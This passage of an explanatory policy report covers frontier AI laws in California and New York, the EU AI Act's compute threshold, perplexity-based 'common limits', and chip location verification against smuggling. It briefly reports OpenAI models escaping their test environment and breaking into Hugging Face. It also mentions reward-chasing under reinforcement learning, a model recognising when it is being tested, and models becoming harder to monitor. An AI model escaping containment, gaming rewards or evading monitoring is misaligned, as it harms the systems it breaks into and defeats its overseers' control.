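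| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| In force | Never | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 does not let the state stop a model's release. Only the attorney general can sue under it, for up to $1 million per violation. New York will allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run could afford either, so the laws depend heavily on publicity and on employees who are willing to report problems.

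Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which mostly required practices that the leading companies had already promised to follow. Industry groups objected that companies would face different rules in every state and that regulating frontier AI should be left to Congress. New York's amendments adopt much of California's approach, which weakens the first objection, although the reporting deadlines still differ. Some safety advocates regretted that SB 53 left out SB 1047's audits and limits on release. Without audits, the public has to rely on a company's own description of how well it followed its safety framework.

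### Federal policy since the repeal

The threshold also appears in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before releasing them. The bill has not become law.

The White House took a different approach in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and the Federal Register published in full as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order directs agencies to work with companies on AI security and to assess how advanced models could help both attackers and defenders in cyberspace. The order has its own category of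 "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models belong to it, using a benchmarking process that may be classified.

Fortune (2026) reported in August that the public and much of the industry still did not know the thresholds. Only a handful of companies had been present when officials discussed the framework, and smaller laboratories feared that it would favour the dominant firms. Testing what a model can do addresses Newsom's complaint about measuring computation instead of risk. But if the tests are secret, a developer cannot work out in advance whether the rules will apply. The main practical reason for using compute in 2023 was that it let developers do this.

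Secrecy has a reasonable purpose here, since a published test of hacking ability could help attackers and would be easier for developers to game, but it creates uncertainty for companies. The law firm Cravath (2026) argues that rules covering only some models need clear criteria, because a qualitative test with many parts would discourage innovation, but that lawmakers should choose the measure carefully. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the practical effect of a published number in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024). He wrote that a company that crossed 10^26 in America would spend a lot of time dealing with government agencies, and that in Europe this would happen at 10^25.

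## The EU AI Act's 10^25 threshold and whether training compute tracks risk

The European threshold in Clark's comparison comes from the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. It is 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at half their peak speed would reach it in about 23 days and would cost about $11 million at $2 per chip-hour.

### What the Act requires above the threshold

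The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses. ChatGPT came out during the negotiations. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) describes how the Council and the Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. The chapter sets fairly light duties for most of these models, mainly about documentation and copyright, and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk".

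The official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* gives two ways a model can enter the stricter category. It may have "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* lists the criteria for designation, which include parameters, training data, compute, test results and reach. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

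The company that puts a model on the market, called the provider, must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can argue in the same notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. If the Commission rejects the argument, the provider must test the model for dangerous abilities, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

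### What counts towards the total

According to a recital (explanatory passage) of the Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, the compute total covers all computation meant to improve a model before release. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines cover models derived from other models, including distilled models and "quantised" ones, which store their parameters at lower precision. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that in both cases the total includes the compute used to train the original model. This closes a loophole for companies that distil their own models. The rule is harder to apply when a company collects answers from a competitor's model, because the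 competitor rarely publishes its training compute.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP of further training. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original training compute of a systemic-risk model, the cutoff is instead a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Few modifications use close to that much compute.

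### How the EU chose the number

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the initial threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were then developing. When negotiators reached agreement in December 2023, the Commission said the threshold would cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The threshold was a little under half of GPT-4's estimated training compute. Neither explanation ties the number to a particular danger, and a recital in the Act describes compute as only one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities.

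Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold when advances in algorithms or hardware mean it no longer reflects the state of the art. The Commission can do so through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not require reopening the whole law. Ansari pointed out in April 2026 that there is no automatic formula for changing the threshold, and it was still 10^25 in the text in force that July.

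### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office also opened channels for whistleblower reports and for complaints from the public and from companies that build on general-purpose models, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

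The first test had already come in July, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, the model-hosting platform. Brando Benifei, one of the MEPs who steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

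The threshold may matter less in these cases than the Act's exemption for research and testing before a product reaches the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the exemption covers the incidents. A model trained with far more than 10^25 FLOP can still cause harm while the Act's duties arguably do not apply.

### A first filter or a poor measure of risk

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds in their 2024 paper on training compute in AI regulation. They accepted that compute is an imperfect measure of risk. They thought regulators should use it to identify models that deserve a closer look, first through notification and then through tests and risk assessments, but should not use it alone to decide what a developer must do.

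Like Anderljung and colleagues in 2023, they valued compute because they considered it easy to measure, known before training begins, and hard to reduce without making the model worse. They found the alternatives too late or too vague. Developers can test capabilities only once a model exists, and the results depend on how hard the testers try. Nobody knows how many users a model will have until after its release.

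Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued by contrast in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the existing thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, fine-tuning and the use of tools can improve a model with little extra training compute. Hooker also doubted that anyone could predict which abilities would appear at which scale, and thought that focusing on future models distracted regulators from harms that current models were already causing.

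One of Hooker's examples was Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters, which Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters easily outperformed a year later. The models differed less in training compute than in size, because Llama was trained on 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. By the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and Llama about 7 × 10^23. Llama was 22 times smaller and used about a fifth of the compute, which is still a large change for a single year.

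The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic, whose co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, many of them much less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. The figure includes training after the initial phase, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), although a commenter there noted that the statement does not rule out Anthropic's largest models exceeding 10^26 FLOP.

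At least one Claude model thus surpassed all earlier models with less than a fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4, which supports Hooker's claim that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable. A 10^26 threshold also no longer works as the first filter Heim and Koessler had in mind, because some of the most capable models fall below it. McCandlish said that reliance on this threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, but outsiders cannot easily check this.

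The EU threshold has held up better, largely because it is lower. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed that American rules for large developers also start at 10^25, which it expects to affect its own models more than most competitors'. The Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. This depends on officials noticing the model and having time to examine it, and LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) already described the Commission as under-resourced in February 2025.

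### How many models exceed the thresholds

Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. GPT-4, probably the first, had come out 27 months earlier. Models above the threshold had therefore become fairly common before the Act's duties applied.

In a 2025 forecast, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26 (both 90% intervals). If models continued to cross 10^25 at the average pace up to mid-2025, only about 77 would exceed it by the end of 2028, so the forecast relies on the pace increasing. This is reasonable to expect while compute gets cheaper and more companies can afford such training runs. Epoch AI similarly projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

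These numbers are based largely on outside estimates, and McCandlish said that people generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. If they also overestimate it for other efficient developers, the counts above 10^26 are too high.

Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run to date. It would catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year. Hooker had also suggested a moving threshold, along with an index that combines several measures of risk. The largest known run, for GPT-6 Astra, took nearly 10^27 FLOP, so Kumar and Manning's threshold would now be just below 10^26 and would miss many of the Claude models that McCandlish described. This approach keeps the number of regulated models manageable, but it depends on the assumption that the largest runs produce the most dangerous models.

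### How a model below the line can match one above it

DeepSeek's reasoning models, released in January 2025, provide a worked example. One of them combined a base model from Alibaba, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, with the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's much larger R1:

1. **Base model.** Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, this took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.
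2. **Reinforcement learning.** DeepSeek made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3, which had taken about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This extra training used some 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of V3's total, or roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP at the same utilisation.
3. **Distillation.** DeepSeek then fine-tuned the Qwen model on 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. At 10,000 training tokens per example, this comes to about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute behind the base model.
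4. **Inference.** The finished model reasons at length, and a user can also run it many times and take the most common answer.

The small distilled model solved 72.6% of the problems on a 2024 American mathematics competition on a single try. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Epoch AI roughly estimates took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, solved 9.3%. The distilled model also scored higher on a set of difficult science questions, with 62% against GPT-4o's 50%. When DeepSeek took the distilled model's most common answer from 64 attempts at each mathematics problem, the score rose to 83.3% without further training.

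The combined training compute for both base models, the reinforcement learning and the fine-tuning is only about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, though Qwen's own synthetic data would add something. The EU's rule on distilled models would therefore not bring this model above the threshold. Nor would the rule on modified models, since the reinforcement learning and the fine-tuning both took far less than a third of the original compute. The extra inference also takes little compute. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, 64 attempts at each of a million problems would take about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, around 1% of the compute used to train the Qwen model.

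The comparison favors the small model, because mathematics suits this kind of training unusually well. GPT-4o could also handle images and speech, and a small model can store fewer facts. But the small model's weakness in other areas would do little to reassure a regulator worried about one dangerous skill, such as finding software flaws.

### Proposals to change or replace the measure

In a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it regularly. In 2025 the increase looked like a sensible way to keep the rules focused on a few leading developers. It looks riskier since Anthropic's disclosure, because the presumption would no longer cover many of the company's 2026 models.

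Another study for the Joint Research Centre proposes deciding whether a modified model counts as new by testing how far its behaviour differs from the original's. This would catch a change that takes little compute but adds a dangerous skill or removes safeguards. However, testing would take more work than calculating compute from chip-hours, and the company could not know whether its model counted as new until it had finished modifying it.

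The European and American thresholds do not count compute used for inference. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (September 2026) argues that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^26 by reasoning longer or making more attempts. These figures are illustrative rather than measured. The DeepSeek example supports the idea that more inference can make up for less training compute, but it does not establish a hundredfold reduction in training compute across all tasks.

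Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models, including identity checks on customers and inspection of a model's written reasoning. Major providers already had the basic technology for 15 of them. A second person independently rated seven of the 20, giving the same rating as Ansari on five and differing by one step on the other two. But according to the analysis of how the methods could fail, none would be adequate against a capable state running its own models, and anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove its built-in restrictions.

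Even when companies cooperate, inference is harder to supervise than training. A large training run has one identifiable customer and lasts for weeks, whereas a model provider receives a constant stream of small requests, many of them from other programs. Checking those requests would also intrude much more on people's privacy. Ansari would therefore keep training thresholds as a first screen and add controls on use, which is close to Heim and Koessler's position.

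### Perplexity as another yardstick

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The calculation uses the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

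log-perplexity = −(average of the logarithms of these probabilities)

OpenAI's figure is about 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, where lower is better. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token was about 40% for GPT-4o and 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI measured the pretraining loss (log-perplexity before reinforcement learning) of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. OpenAI's best internal model was at 0.732 in November, so at the recent rate the company would enter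 that range in early 2027.

Pachocki wanted developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that they named no first limit, no one to check compliance and no penalty for breaking the rules.

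Comparing companies would also take some work. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their average log-perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total log-perplexity of 100. If one splits the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 250, they score 0.5 and 0.4. Companies could fix this by dividing by characters instead of tokens and using the same text, but they would have to keep that text out of everyone's training data.

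Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures, called the measure an excellent research tool and offered to work on shared ones, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it misses whatever a model learns through reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) sets OpenAI's figures beside the models' scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index:

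| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out the same gap between GPT-4o and o3. The objection is strong against a limit based on perplexity alone but weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which included other measurements.

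Kaplan also thought the number was easy to game. A developer could change the final stage of pretraining so that a model predicted text slightly less well but was just as capable after reinforcement learning. Customers do not choose models by perplexity, so a worse score would cost the company almost nothing. To make a model look worse on capability tests, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

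Finally, a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan considered more dangerous. Flawed rewards can teach a model to chase scores in ways its developer never wanted. Kaplan offered some evidence that stronger base models behave better. In Anthropic's automated audits, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the large Fable 5.2, with two medium-sized models in between. Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan acknowledged that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. OpenAI is instead concerned about stronger base models, because models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

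Kaplan would keep perplexity as an early warning and combine it with capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to employees', which OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to allow. This approach still uses information about compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate their compute, because experiments and synthetic data can use a lot of it even when no single training run comes near 10^26 FLOP.

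## Chip location verification and the Chip Security Act

Smugglers have moved large numbers of AI chips into China since the United States restricted their export in October 2022. BIS can refuse a licence, but once a chip is abroad the agency has no routine way to find out where it goes. Location verification, meaning technical or physical checks that a chip is where its owner says it is, could supply some of that information. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require it for advanced chips sold abroad.

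### How many chips reach China

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. In the same interview, Jacob Feldgoise of CSET explains that American indictments and investigative journalism have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum for such totals. He says researchers at Epoch AI and CNAS then built statistical models to estimate how much smuggling had gone undetected.

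The estimate of total smuggling depends heavily on the share assumed to go undetected. If half goes undetected, the true total is twice the known amount, and if 90% does, it is ten times as much.

An average of 225,000 smuggled chips a year would slightly exceed the 200,000 that the head of BIS thought Huawei could make in 2025. But even if all 450,000 smuggled chips were as fast as an H100, together they would have less than a third of the computing capacity of the largest known data centre in November 2026.

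Other figures describe single routes or deals, and some probably overlap:

- The Financial Times found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion reached China in three months, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.
- A New York Times report described a vendor in Shenzhen arranging a shipment worth more than $100 million. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites this report and a Bloomberg one about 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, that went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.
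- Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace three likely routes into China. They include purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

A typical smuggling scheme starts with a legal sale to a distributor or shell company in a country such as Malaysia. The buyer relabels the chips, sends them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to as many as 10,000. Nvidia often does not sell directly to the final user, so a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, any of whom can divert it.

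Prosecutors have brought cases in several countries. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025, reportedly over chips bound for DeepSeek. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. President Trump said the same day that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting servers to China, alleging that they used dummy servers to deceive auditors. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* warns that shipping agents, banks and data centre operators now face enforcement too.

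American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in selected AI chip shipments, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The devices can expose one smuggling ring, but only if officials already suspect the shipment.

The largest open case concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore company that the treasury and commerce secretaries have clashed over. McGuire (2026) reports in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a newly created Singapore entity took it over. Three weeks before the takeover, BIS had blocked sales to companies with headquarters in China. Megaspeed had no customers and $33 million in assets at the end of 2023, yet it later bought billions of dollars' worth of chips.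 Reuters found $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia equipment in 2024 and 2025, some with a subsidiary of Alibaba. According to Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026), these records do not prove the equipment reached China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the United States put it on a trade restriction list on 23 November 2026.

These cases weaken the early claim that, because chips are physical, governments can easily keep people from getting them. In 2019, Matheny said chipmaking machines were hard to smuggle because they were large and fragile, but a chip can travel as ordinary freight under a false label. Still, a smuggler has to buy and move every chip, so export controls can make chips scarcer and more expensive in China, though not unobtainable.

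### How a delay limits the distance

Muehlhauser's 2023 list of policy ideas included tracking all advanced chips but did not say how. In 2024 IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compared several methods and favoured one that measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. CSET calls this ping-based verification. It works as follows:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message containing a new random number, so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
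2. The chip signs the message with a secret key stored in its hardware, as in remote attestation, and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and records how long the exchange took.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Slow equipment or a winding cable can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. Radio signals travel about 300 km per millisecond, so a verifier who wanted to allow for a radio link would use a limit of 1,500 km.

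Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Singapore, is almost 2,000 km away, so a chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be in China, even on the cautious calculation. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a chip would have to respond to a server there in little more than a millisecond to rule out China. Measurements from several servers can narrow the area further. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

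Satellite navigation is more precise, but its signals do not reach well into data centres and are easy to fake. The delay method also needs little new hardware, because modern Nvidia chips can already prove their identity. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. The network would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each a year, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A demonstration with H100s used ordinary Google cloud servers, so the real cost could be lower. Even the high estimate is far less than the $1 billion that the smuggling trade was worth in three months.

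### What a location check cannot show

A fast response proves that a chip is nearby, but a slow or missing one could mean that the chip is in China, in a warehouse, out of order, or on a congested network. Officials could question the last known buyer, but they would not know where the chip was. The method also assumes that nobody has extracted the chip's secret key, an assumption that is least safe when a hostile government is involved.

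Location is also only part of what an export control may restrict. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats verifying a chip's location, its user and its use as separate tasks. A server in Singapore can confirm that a chip is in Malaysia, but not that the company renting it is independent of China or that the chip isn't being used to train a military model. A chip could therefore pass a location check while Chinese developers use it remotely. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in December 2026, the chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (full statement in Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

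Other measures deal with remote use of chips. BIS's rule of November 2026 covers chips that serve Chinese companies from data centres abroad. For data centres in the United States, Representatives John Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer proposed a bill in June 2026 that would make cloud companies check their customers' identities, as Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) reports.

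### CSET's comparison of tracking methods

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in October 2026 by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares pings with the alternatives. The researchers assessed whether five kinds of method were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software and geolocation. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. All the others fell short on security, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

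| Method | What officials learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ping-based verification | The greatest distance between the chip and a trusted server | Cannot locate a chip that does not answer, or identify its user |
| Physical inspection | Whether the chip is in the building, and something about who runs the site | Slow, expensive and dependent on access |
| Company attestation | What the company says about its chips | A dishonest company can sign a false statement |

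Feldgoise and colleagues then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating for each the cost of pings and physical inspections and how many diverted chips each method should detect. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. CSET concludes that the best system would probably rely on pings and add a small number of physical inspections.

The result makes sense, because a ping can reach every connected chip at little extra cost. If 1% of exported chips have gone missing, inspectors who check 1,000 at random will find about ten missing. Software could query the whole stock in the meantime, but somebody would have to investigate its false alarms. The very large number of scenarios provides only limited reassurance, because they all come from one model. They show that the ranking holds as the model's assumptions vary, but they cannot test the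 assumptions that all the scenarios share.

The researchers also made no promise about how much smuggling the system would prevent. It would give BIS leads and make smuggling more expensive, since smugglers would have to spend money to avoid detection. Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how many would give up. CSET recommends that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria, including pings and physical inspections.

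### From the 2025 bill to the committee's version

Location verification entered policy before Congress took it up. BIS had created a scheme that gave approved foreign data centres easier access to chips if they could show that the chips had stayed in the country. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* notes that the scheme named delay-based checks as one way to do this. CNAS (2025) recommended that chip designers add software that would let an owner prove a chip was not in China, and that BIS require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip, so that officials would know whom to ask when one went missing.

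Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties, including Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and Moolenaar, sponsored a House version. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would require controlled AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" before export, such as regular check-ins with a server, and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. In July 2025, the White House told the government to explore location verification in its AI Action Plan.

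In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a slower and more flexible version. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the two:

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic security mechanism for exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Government assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
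| Use of the stronger mechanisms | Commerce Department must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce Department may require them, up to two years after the assessment |

Stronger mechanisms might therefore arrive four years after enactment, or never. The committee's version also lets the Commerce Department decide what counts as a basic mechanism. The department could require pings or accept periodic inspections, which Rehman criticises because a company that knows the date can prepare. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company attestations as a third option. If the department accepted attestations alone, the law would add little to the paperwork that smugglers already falsify.

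The committee's text applies when a company exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so it would do little about chips that smugglers have already taken into China. A separate clause allows the department to record the location and user of every exported chip. Rehman wants this to be compulsory, partly because an AI treaty might later need such a register. Shavit's design for verifying training runs also depends on a chip register.

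### The industry's objections

Chip companies have opposed the bill. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups called the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a study of technical feasibility first. The association wrote in March 2026 that the requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

That objection has some force against mechanisms built into the silicon, since a major change to a chip's design takes two to three years. It is weaker against pings. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute says Nvidia's chips already contain the necessary key, and IAPS estimated that a software system could be ready in as little as six months, half the time the committee's deadline allows. "Untested" is partly fair, because the H100 demonstration was small and did not involve determined smugglers.

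Another objection concerns trust. In August 2025, after Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips, Nvidia said the chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Its reason was that hackers could exploit such features (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). This is a sound argument against a hidden off-switch, but neither the bill nor a ping requires one, and a ping does not reveal the data on the chip.

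Foreign customers might still prefer chips that do not report to an American company. Huawei could benefit, but less so while it cannot make enough chips to meet demand in China. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that supports the bill, responds to fears of surveillance by pointing out that companies would hold the location data. The companies would notify the authorities only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

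This arrangement protects customers but weakens enforcement somewhat, because the company that profits from a sale also decides whether the evidence against its customer is credible. McGuire similarly thinks Megaspeed shows the risk of leaving export enforcement to private companies. In a legal critique, Shao (2026) finds the bill's purpose reasonable but argues that its vague language and missing enforcement provisions could make it ineffective while still harming American chipmakers.

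### Nvidia's private view and its own tracking software

Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed that chip tracking was technically possible. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes his account of their reaction: "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked about it. Foster's account would be weak evidence on its own because he has an interest in the bill's success.

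Nvidia's products support location verification, however. In late 2025 the company introduced Fleet Intelligence, free software that lets customers monitor their GPUs and verify each GPU's identity and location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes the software as using data from the servers and communication delays, much as the bill's supporters had proposed.

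On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States, but gave no start date. It also created the post of chief compliance officer and promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery. Bloomberg, cited in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026), described this as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

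The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken into China in two years. The new rule will increase that coverage, but it does not apply to universities or to resellers without a cloud business. Nvidia could also relax the rule at any time, which it could not do with a law.

Some sellers might accept tracking if it made exports easier. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a regional base in Malaysia. Rudometkin complained that BIS's new licence requirements were delaying sales to customers who had already passed background checks. He said he would gladly use the tracking software if it helped win approval.

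### Jensen Huang's testimony

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He reversed this position before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, telling Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling. *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China* (Cirrone, 2026) reports that he blamed a global supply chain with many tiers.

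Huang said that Nvidia had complied with export controls and that he had probably become aware of possible smuggling around 2025. Senators pressed him on how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but he gave no number. His testimony showed that Nvidia accepts that smuggling happens, but it did not narrow the estimates of its scale. McGuire wants investigators to work with Nvidia and its customers to establish how many chips went to which data centres. A working tracking system would have made this much easier.

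### Where the bill stands

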